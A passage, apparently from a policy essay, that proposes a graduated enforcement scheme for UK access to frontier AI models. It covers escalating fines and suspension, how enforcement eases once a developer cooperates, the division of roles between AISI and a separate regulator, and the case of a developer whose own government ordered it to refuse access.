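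The regulator would also need the power to skip steps. If a model had already helped someone attack a hospital, it should not have to wait until day 25. As Baldwin and Black argued, persuasion is a poor first response to a catastrophe. In such a case the law could allow an immediate suspension for a few days, with written reasons to the developer and the kind of quick hearing before a judge that Anthropic did not receive in June.

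Enforcement should ease as predictably as it escalates. Once the developer supplied the model, the fines would stop and AISI would add the date of access to its public notice. The next request would begin with an ordinary email. A developer that cooperated for several releases might earn a shorter form or a faster test, which would add a small pyramid of supports to the enforcement pyramid.

AISI would carry out the first two steps and a separate regulator the next three. A minister or judge would decide on suspension. The regulator would ask AISI only whether it had received the model, unless the testers had found an imminent danger. Most conversations between engineers would then stay out of the enforcement file.

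If the developer's own government had told it to refuse, the British authorities would need to stop at the second step and raise the matter with that government. Fining OpenAI for obeying the White House would punish the company for a decision it might not control. If a public notice gave the American request as the reason for the refusal, Parliament would at least know which government to question.
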